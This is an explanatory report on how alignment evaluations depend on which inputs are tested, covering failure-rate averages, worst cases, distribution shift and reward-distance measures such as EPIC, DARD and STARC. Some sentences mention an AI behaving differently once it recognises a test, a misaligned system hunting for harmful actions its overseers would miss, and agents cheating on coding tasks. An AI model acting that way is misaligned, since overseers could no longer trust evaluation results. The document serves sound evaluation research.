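# Which inputs alignment evaluations average over, and who chooses them

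## Why the same model gets different scores on different inputs

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers run them to check the developers' work. The result is usually a number, such as the share of prompts that a chatbot answered with dangerous instructions, or the share of coding tasks on which an agent cheated. Most of these numbers are averages over a set of inputs that someone chose. The same model can score far better or worse on a different set, and the ranking of two models can reverse.

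A language model's input is the whole conversation so far, including any instructions the developer placed before it, not just the user's last message. For a robot or a game-playing program, the input is the situation at the moment the system acts, which researchers call the state. A trained model is a policy, meaning a rule that maps each input to a response or an action. When researchers evaluate reward functions, which score what a policy does, they also average over a chosen set of situations, called a coverage distribution.

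### What the average contains

Let h(x) be the chance that a model fails on input x, and let Q(x) be the probability with which the evaluation draws that input. The score is then

M(Q) = Σ Q(x) h(x),

summed over every possible x. Q is the test distribution. Real use has a distribution of its own, the deployment distribution P, and M(P) is the failure rate that users actually meet. Before release an evaluator can measure only M(Q), while M(P) is often what everyone wants to know.

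The failure term is a probability because language models choose their words partly at random. The same question can draw a thousand refusals and then one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity a query's elicitation probability. It can differ greatly between inputs that a person would treat as the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests from a public test set called StrongREJECT, had another model reword each one 25 times without any trickery, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. Rewording could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. In one example, picked because it is extreme, the model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about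 spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance on the worst of the 25 rewordings.

A failure rate therefore describes both a model and the way it was tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says a measured harm rate also depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and how) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even though the model stays the same. The software around the model also affects its behaviour. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical products built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medication before it recommends anything.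 The products behave differently despite using identical weights, so testing the model alone cannot distinguish them.

### The choices hidden in Q

An evaluator chooses Q through several smaller decisions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) are unusually open about theirs in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They estimated failure rates by giving a new model the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and letting it write the next reply. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, traffic from outside software, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, and they caution that their estimates best represent the remaining conversations.

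Their unit was the user turn, which they sampled uniformly. Someone who sends a hundred messages thus carries a hundred times the weight of someone who sends one. Then there was the time window. Williams and colleagues drew on a long stretch of past traffic and later came to think that the most recent weeks might have served better, because for many kinds of misbehaviour the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. (Changes to the system prompt during those months muddy that comparison.)

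Even with a fixed list of questions, evaluators still have to decide who is asking them. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a scale on which a judge rates how likely an answer is to harm a particular user. Advice to take on a large debt gets the top rating, near-certain harm, when the user has no income. Choosing Q includes deciding whether to include such users in the test population, and how many.

### Two models that change places

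Suppose that model A fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of attacks, meaning inputs that somebody wrote to make it fail. Model B fails on 0.5% of ordinary requests and 5% of attacks. If attacks make up a share a of the inputs, the two scores are

M_A = 0.001(1 − a) + 0.20a

M_B = 0.005(1 − a) + 0.05a

and they are equal when 0.004(1 − a) = 0.15a, which gives a = 0.004/0.154, or about 2.6%.

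| Share of attacks in the test | Model A fails | Model B fails | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.50% | A |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.55% | A |
| 2.6% | 0.62% | 0.62% | neither |
| 10% | 2.09% | 0.95% | B |
| 50% | 10.05% | 2.75% | B |

A team that tests on everyday traffic will prefer A, a team that tests mostly on attacks will prefer B, and both will have measured correctly. Even with the same users, messages and models, the choice of unit can change which model looks safer. Suppose 1% of users are attackers, and each sends ten times as many messages as an ordinary user. If the evaluator weights every user equally, attacks count for 1% of the score and A looks safer. If the evaluator weights every message equally, attacks count for 10 in every 109, about 9.2%, and B looks safer, failing on 0.91% of inputs against A's 1.93%.

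### Zero failures in testing, many in use

Suppose a model never fails under Q, so that M(Q) = 0. No term in the sum is negative, so h(x) must be zero wherever Q(x) is above zero. Where Q(x) is zero, h(x) can be anything up to 1. If an evaluator tests only in English and 30% of users write in other languages, a model could get a perfect score and still fail 30% of the time in use.

Including the other languages at a very low rate hardly helps. Suppose they make up one test input in 100,000, and the model fails on all of them and on nothing else. Then M(Q) is 0.001%, M(P) is still 30%, and a test of 1,000 inputs would show no failures about 99 times in 100.

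Getting from Q to P takes an assumption that ties them together. It may be an assumption about the distributions. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, work from a standard identity:

Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] h(x) = Σ P(x) h(x).

The test average becomes the deployment average if each test result is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), the number of times as common its input is in use as in the test. If this ratio never exceeds some number B, M(P) can be at most B times M(Q). In the language example B is 30,000, so the bound holds, but an evaluator would have to know M(Q) to within about one part in 100,000 to use it. Adil and Błasiok point out that if the two distributions do not overlap at all, the deployment average cannot be estimated from test results, even by someone who knows both distributions exactly. The identity also assumes that h is the same function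 in the test and in use, which is false if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one.

Alternatively, the assumption may be about h: a model that does well on the tested inputs will do well on similar ones. People make the same assumption about drivers when they trust a driving test. Domain adaptation theory studies how to learn from one kind of data and predict on another. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this takes more than the right label for each input staying the same. The two sets of inputs must also be close, in a technical sense that depends on the classifiers under consideration, and some classifier among them must do well on both. This theory concerns training a classifier, whereas an evaluator tests a finished model, but in both cases results from Q cannot by themselves show that P is similar enough.

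The rewording results are a reason not to assume that h changes smoothly from one phrasing to the next in language models. Yet when Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 reworded requests at random, estimates from 30% of them predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well. A random split makes P and Q the same, so this result shows how well careful sampling can work when P and Q don't differ.

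### A policy helps to choose its own states

In a task with many steps, P cannot be a fixed list of probabilities, as it has been so far, because each action affects which inputs the system gets next. The clearest result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write d_π for the average distribution of states that a policy π visits when it runs for T steps. The usual test measures the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits. If that rate is ε, the expected number of mistakes on the states the learner itself visits can reach T²ε, a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in earlier work.

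On the expert's states, a learner with error rate ε makes about Tε mistakes over a run of T steps. But its first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy and may get every remaining step wrong. This can happen when a car trained only on data from the middle of the road drifts towards the verge. Each first mistake can therefore lead to up to T more, which gives a bound of T times Tε, or T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the learner would make about one mistake in every ten runs on the expert's states, but the bound is ten mistakes in each run.

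As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, which changes the training distribution. They run the learner, ask the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and training uses the standard logarithmic loss. The quadratic figure is therefore a worst case that some ways of training avoid.

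No fixed distribution of inputs is neutral between policies. An evaluator who tests two policies on the expert's states favours the one that resembles the expert. If the evaluator instead tests each policy on the states it reaches itself, which researchers call on-policy testing, the two scores are averages over different inputs. The same is true of conversations, since a model's early replies stay in the input and shape what the user writes next. It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that an older model had begun, and in preliminary experiments they gained little from simulating more than one new turn. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has more room to drift, because many of those calls change the files and systems it will encounter later.

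### Averages, worst cases and weights for harm

Instead of averaging h(x), we can take its maximum over all inputs. The maximum requires no distribution, and M(P) can never exceed it, whatever P is, so a low maximum would make it unnecessary to link Q to P. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a similar reason for studying worst-case performance. They note that a shift in distribution can make rare failures much more likely.

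Current models fail on some inputs. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plain harmful requests to five small open models that had undergone safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random samples per request. If the maximum failure rate is close to 1 for every model, it can't be used to tell the models apart.

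In practice researchers take the maximum over a sample. Jones and colleagues define worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. They also define behaviour frequency as the share of queries whose elicitation probability passes a threshold. All three depend on the distribution the queries come from, so researchers still have to choose one.

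Alignment researchers have several reasons for assuming the worst, and the reasons call for different tests. An attacker searches for inputs with high h, and a misaligned AI system might search in the same way for a harmful action that its overseers would miss. If an opponent is choosing in this way, the right quantity to measure is the maximum, or the highest value the opponent can find. An average is suitable when most of the options are bad but nobody is selecting the bad ones. For example, if half the policies that training might produce were safe and training favoured neither half, the chance of getting a safe one would be one in two.

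Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that is secure under this assumption is also secure under milder ones. Some researchers study bad scenarios because they expect their work to make the most difference there. Others worry about many separate accidents, each improbable, or distrust their own optimism. These reasons lead to different answers when someone objects that a test scenario is far-fetched. A scenario's rarity in ordinary use gives no protection against an opponent, but researchers concerned with improbable accidents need to estimate how rare each one is. Critics of planning for the worst case add that machine learning systems usually can't be made to behave well on every possible input, and that the design with the best worst case may perform poorly in all other cases.

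Neither the average nor the maximum accounts for how bad a failure is. A harm-weighted measure multiplies each term by a weight c(x) for the severity of failure, giving Σ Q(x) h(x) c(x). This affects the ranking of models in the same way as a change in Q. In the two-model example, if a failure under attack does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, B overtakes A when attacks make up about 0.27% of inputs, instead of 2.6%.

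*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) uses a severity-weighted score alongside the plain attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that produced a harmful disclosure. The score gives low, medium and high severity the weights 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and reduces the penalty when judges disagree or the answer carries a disclaimer. These weights make a high-severity disclosure count three times as much as a low-severity one, but the ratio could have been thirty, and no amount of test data could show which is right.

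### Forecasting, finding and comparing

Software engineers argued about test distributions long before language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes operational testing, which draws inputs as users will, from debug testing, which chooses inputs to find faults. Operational testing supports an estimate of reliability. Debug testing may find more faults, but fixing them barely improves the program if they almost never occur in use. Using simple mathematical models, Frankl and colleagues found some cases where operational testing produced the more reliable program and others where debug testing did. They measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes failure, but noted that the consequences of different faults can vary greatly.

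For a forecast, then, Q should be as close to P as possible. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) adds that a description of use has to include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as typical ones, each at its true frequency. For finding failures, copying P is inefficient because most of the sample would be inputs the model handles well. A better Q for this purpose gives more weight to inputs where h is likely to be high, but its average no longer estimates anything about ordinary use.

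Williams and colleagues compared how well two sets of prompts predicted changes in how often a model produces disallowed content. One was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The other was a uniform sample of real traffic. Among types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the uniform sample.

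Comparing two models makes a different demand again. The gap between their scores is

M_A(Q) − M_B(Q) = Σ Q(x) [h_A(x) − h_B(x)],

so inputs on which the models behave alike contribute nothing. If one model has the lower h on every input, it wins or ties under every Q, and the choice affects only the margin. Otherwise the evaluator has to say which inputs matter. A sample rich in inputs where the models differ will separate them cheaply, though the size of the gap will then say little about real use. A high success rate for the attacks is no guide to whether a sample does this. Kaur's example is an attack that works 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, from which an evaluator learns nothing about which kind is under test.

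Both models must also face the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between quantities that aren't comparable. Even the number of attempts per request can change which model looks safer. On the requests that Angell and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each model had only a few attempts per request, but less safe when each had more than about a thousand.

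## How the distance between two reward functions depends on where it is measured

A failure rate measures how a finished model behaves. In reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a policy to earn as much reward as possible, evaluators can also check the reward function, which defines the goal. An error in the reward function can spoil the policy even if training works well. For most real tasks nobody can write the reward function down, so developers learn one from demonstrations or from people's judgements. They then want to know how far the learned reward function is from the true one. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this distance, and the result can depend heavily on which situations the evaluator includes.

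### Why not just train a policy and watch it

The usual test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and list its faults. Training takes a lot of compute. If the policy behaves badly, the evaluator can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that the reward is right. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent that can reach A goes there and passes the test. If A is out of reach after deployment, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

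Comparing the two reward functions directly avoids training, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling every reward leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, though the numbers are now far apart. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs reverses every preference while barely changing the numbers. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour.

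### Rewards that differ only on paper

When an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. The reward function assigns each transition a number R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards over a run, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

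Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no optimal policy. Potential shaping doesn't either. A designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Designers do this to give a learner earlier hints, for instance by paying it for getting closer to a goal. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

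[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In an endless run only −Φ(s₀) is left, and because the policy doesn't affect the starting state, every policy gains or loses the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment, and that any other kind of addition changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

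Gleave and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. They want the distance between equivalent rewards to be zero.

### Building the EPIC distance

Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it has two steps. The first removes the shaping. The evaluator chooses a distribution over states, D_S, and one over actions, D_A, and replaces each reward by a canonical version:

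C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over random draws, with S and S′ drawn independently from D_S and A from D_A. The first term in the brackets is the average reward for leaving s′, the second is the average reward for leaving s, and the third is an overall average that removes any constant.

We can see why this works by shaping a reward that is zero everywhere, which gives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If m is the average potential under D_S, the three bracketed terms become γ²m − γΦ(s′), −γm + Φ(s), and −γ²m + γm. Added to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), they give zero. The shaping term cancels in the same way for any reward, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

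The cancellation works for any D_S and D_A, but the canonical form depends on them. Gleave and colleagues show that if a learned reward is wrong by λ on a single transition (x, u, x′), the correction that EPIC applies to other transitions changes by at most λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x′). With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, this bound is about 0.0025λ. If x′ instead has half the state probability, the bound is about fifty times as large. They recommend spreading D_S and D_A widely so that no one transition has much influence.

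The second step compares the two canonical rewards by their correlation ρ:

Pearson distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The Pearson distance is 0 when the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. It doesn't depend on the scale of either reward, because correlation doesn't. To compute the correlation, the evaluator must supply a third distribution over transitions, the coverage distribution D. The EPIC distance between two reward functions is the Pearson distance between their canonical forms over D. Gleave and colleagues took D_S and D_A from D in most of their experiments, so D was the only distribution left to choose.

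The second step alone shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a proxy reward is accurate on three of four states and badly wrong on the fourth.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.825 |
| Little weight on state 4 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.061 |
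| No weight on state 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If all four states have equal weight, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is −0.36, and the proxy looks worse than an unrelated reward. With a weight of only one in ten thousand on the fourth state, the correlation rises to 0.993 and the proxy looks excellent, though neither reward has changed. An agent that trains on the proxy and can reach all four states will go to the fourth and receive a true reward of zero.

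EPIC takes little compute. A quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds on a simple task, where Gleave and colleagues estimate that training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours. EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. When the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate, benchmark makers can therefore build a good stand-in once and measure learned rewards against that. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, any learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. This bound holds only if all the distances are measured with the same distributions.

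### What K has to cover

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the proxy instead of the one that is truly best. For true reward R_A and proxy R_B,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is a number that links D to the behaviour of two policies, the one that is optimal for R_A and the one that is optimal for R_B. For every transition and every time step, K times the probability that D gives the transition must be at least the probability that either policy makes it at that step. If at some step a policy has a one-in-two chance of making a transition to which D gives 0.001, K is at least 500. If D gives it zero, no K will do and the theorem offers no guarantee at all.

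K, like the number B earlier, caps how much more common an input can be in use than in the test. Here the inputs in use are the ones the optimal policies encounter. In the toy case, suppose the proxy's policy goes to state 4 and stays there. With equal weights, K is 4 and K times the distance is 3.3. With little weight on state 4, K is 10,000 and the product is about 610. Reducing the weight on state 4 therefore cuts the distance by a factor of 13 but raises the bound on the damage by a factor of about 185.

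Computing K requires both optimal policies, which EPIC was designed to avoid finding. An evaluator can instead choose a D broad enough to cover whatever those policies might do. A uniform D always works when the states and actions are finite, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 cells and four moves. If the agent can only step to a neighbouring cell, there are at most 400 possible transitions, and spreading D evenly over those alone brings K down to 400 or less. That makes the bound a hundred times tighter at a given distance, but it may no longer hold if a door opens in the grid and the agent makes a move that D left out. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and the evaluator has to decide which transitions are plausible.

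When γ is 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, so the theorem is more useful as a condition on D than as a forecast of the loss. The theorem also works in only one direction, since a large EPIC distance need not mean a large regret. For example, if the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

### A maze with a mirage in it

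Gleave and colleagues tested how much D matters in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a small object must move around a wall to reach a goal. They collected transitions from a random policy, an expert that heads for the goal, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then compared four learned rewards with the true one. One was learned by regression on reward labels and another from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function and a policy against each other using an expert's demonstrations. One of these depended on the state alone and the other on state and action.

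They also wrote a reward called Mirage by hand to fool the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot across the wall, far from the agent's start, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000 and the average true return of policies trained on each reward. Returns nearer zero are better.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return after training |
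|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards keep the same order in every column, and each distance changes by less than a factor of two. The order also predicts which rewards train good policies, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. For the kinds of errors these learning methods make, EPIC hardly depends on which of the three distributions the evaluator picks.

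Mirage behaves differently. Under expert coverage, its distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself, which is zero apart from sampling error, because the expert almost never goes near the mirage. Under random coverage, Mirage has a lower distance than all four learned rewards, but the estimate is very noisy. Its 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 35, while the intervals for the learned rewards are within 1% of their means. This noise would be expected if the result depends on how often a random walk reaches the right spot. Only the mixture reveals the problem with Mirage, because expert actions lead around the wall and random actions then lead off the expert's path. Even then, Mirage has a slightly lower distance than the state-only AIRL reward, which trained a somewhat better policy.

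Gleave and colleagues take the result as support for broad coverage. That support relies on hindsight, because they knew where the mirage was and could see that 397 was the right sort of answer. An evaluator with an unfamiliar reward function would have three conflicting numbers and couldn't tell from them whether a fourth distribution would give yet another. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any method that treats the reward as a black box can predict only what happens on transitions included in the test.

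The AIRL rewards show the same limit without any trickery. The policies trained alongside them did well, with true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did very badly, an early example of a proxy that fails when a policy is optimised for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies took but failed on the different transitions a new policy met while learning the task.

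EPIC was steadier than the two alternatives Gleave and colleagues built for comparison. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) adds up each reward over whole runs and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. Shaping changes each total by an amount that depends on the starting state, so if starting states vary, a suitable choice of potentials can push the ERC distance arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches the rewards equivalent to the first for the one closest to the second, then divides the distance between them by the distance an all-zero reward would get. The search is slow and often misses the best answer. On a simple task where the agent moves along a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 under ERC, 0.58 under NPEC, and less than 0.001 under EPIC.

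NPEC and ERC were also more sensitive than EPIC to coverage in the maze. Under NPEC with random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was. With expert coverage, it was only twice as far. The same change in coverage reduced the ratio from 22 to about 1.5 under ERC, and from about 8 to about 5 under EPIC.

### Four bad places to look

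Gleave and colleagues also tried coverage distributions that no careful evaluator would choose. The first takes states, actions and next states from random behaviour but shuffles them, so that most of the resulting transitions make no physical sense. The second invents states and next states from a bell curve. The third confines the random policy to a tiny square that doesn't contain the goal, and the fourth uses a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal. These are the EPIC distances, again multiplied by 1,000:

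| Reward | Shuffled | Invented | Tiny square | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under only one of the four, but their figures show it changing under two, the tiny square and the wrong corner. In the tiny square, the regression reward scores 705, almost exactly what two unrelated rewards would score, even though it trained a nearly perfect policy. This is probably because the true reward varies so little over such a small area that small errors in the learned reward outweigh the variation.

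Shuffled and invented transitions distort the ranking less than real transitions from the wrong part of the maze. An evaluator who collects data from a system that works but explores little gets something like the latter. Mirage looks better than every learned reward under all four distributions.

### Should transitions that cannot happen count?

EPIC has to evaluate rewards on impossible transitions even when D contains only possible ones. Its first step draws the next state S′ without regard to where the agent is, so for a home robot it uses the reward for being in the kitchen at one moment and the attic at the next. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible in the training environment may become possible after deployment. They wanted their distance to remain valid even if there is a change in the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to next states.

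Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is meaningless on such transitions. Nothing like them appeared in its training data, so its values there are arbitrary, and EPIC averages those values into every canonical reward. They propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which keeps the Pearson step and changes the first one:

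C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s by taking action A, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. To draw them, the evaluator needs a transition model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The last term still pairs states that may not follow one another, though they are usually close together. Shaping cancels as it does in EPIC.

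Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls. One of their rewards, written by hand, equals a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and is random noise on every impossible one. With random coverage, its EPIC distance was 642 on the same scale of 1,000, and its DARD distance was zero. Policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the shaped true reward. A reward learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 690 and a DARD distance of 28, and policies trained on it also did well. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses, the EPIC distance dropped to 14, which is good evidence that the impossible transitions had caused the high figure.

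In the other task, Reacher, a simulated robot arm moves its tip to a target. Policies trained on the regression reward earned an average of 82.3, and those trained on a preference-based reward earned 32.8. Under EPIC with random coverage, the preference-based reward was closer to the true reward, at a distance of 165 against 182 for the regression reward. Under DARD, the regression reward was closer, at 49.7 against 63.5, which agrees with how the policies performed.

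These experiments judge each reward by policies trained and tested under the same dynamics, where impossible transitions can do no harm. In that setting, EPIC's distance of 642 for the noisy reward is a false alarm. If the robot's successor could climb stairs, or a software agent gained access to a new tool, some of the noise would apply to actions the agent could take, and the warning would be correct. Wulfe and colleagues accept that two rewards that differ only on transitions outside the training data could justifiably count as different. The choice between DARD and EPIC therefore depends on what deployment will be like, which can't be determined from reward values. DARD suits physical systems whose dynamics won't change. An evaluator who can't guarantee that has reason to want EPIC's broader coverage, but EPIC then relies on values that are more or less arbitrary when the reward is learned.

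DARD restricts attention to feasible transitions, but its distances still depend on the coverage distribution. In Reacher, the regression reward's distance rose from 49.7 with random coverage to 184 with expert coverage, and the preference-based reward's rose from 63.5 to 251. The regression reward had the smaller distance both times. But a DARD distance means little unless the reader knows which transitions it came from, since a distance of 100 would be worse than both rewards with random coverage and better than both with expert coverage.

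The transition model can also hide differences between reward functions. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a model learned from ordinary driving, in which collisions are so rare that the model never predicts one. If the comparison data also contain no crashes, two rewards that disagree only about collisions may appear identical, even though collisions are what a safety evaluator cares about most.

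DARD also does badly where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward. In PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD gave a regression reward a distance of 195 with random coverage, while EPIC gave it 15. DARD compares each transition only with those nearby, so when their rewards hardly differ, small errors in the learned reward dominate the result. When they made each time step five times as long, so that one step made more difference, the DARD distance fell to 16. For the same reason, they had already added a reward for reaching the goal and lengthened the time steps in the Reacher task, so the Reacher results come from conditions that suit DARD.

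### STARC and bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues criticise both distances. They first extend Gleave and colleagues' regret bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, because real training seldom finds the optimum. They then object that EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward function, ‖R_A‖₂, which can be huge even when the returns that policies can achieve hardly differ. For example, if the best possible policy earns only 1.1 more than the worst, a loss of 1 is close to the largest possible, but a bound that scales with a reward of size 1,000 could allow that loss at a very small EPIC distance. They argue that regret should be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, and they prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way. It gives no lower bound either, because two rewards that rank all policies identically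 can have a positive EPIC distance.

Skalse and colleagues object that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD and that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle regardless of its actions. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. Every policy gets zero return under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. This result depends on the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with the two states of each transition drawn independently, which includes impossible transitions in the comparison, while Wulfe and colleagues drew transitions from actual behaviour. On the transitions that occur in the cycle, both transformed rewards are always zero, so the correlation between them is undefined.

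STARC, which stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with a common recipe. The evaluator puts both rewards into a standard form, divides each by a measure of its size, and takes the distance between the results. The standard form has to remove potential shaping and one more harmless difference. If an action can lead to several next states, only the average reward over those states affects the expected return, so moving reward from one next state to another while keeping the average fixed changes nothing. One standard form that Skalse and colleagues recommend is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

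c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's real dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is how much the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then going back to the fixed policy, and impossible transitions do not affect it.

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the first reward, J₂(π) its expected return under the second, and d the STARC distance between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

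J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst achievable returns under the first reward. So if training on a proxy moves a policy from π₁ to π₂, the distance limits how much true return the move can cost. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with another constant, L: for any two rewards, some pair of policies loses at least L times the gap times d. A large STARC distance is therefore a real warning, which a large EPIC distance may not be.

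It follows that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards, but two such distances can still rank rewards differently. For example, if two distances always agree to within a factor of two, one could put proxy X at 0.1 and proxy Y at 0.3 while the other puts X at 0.2 and Y at 0.15. X would then be the better proxy under the first distance, and Y under the second.

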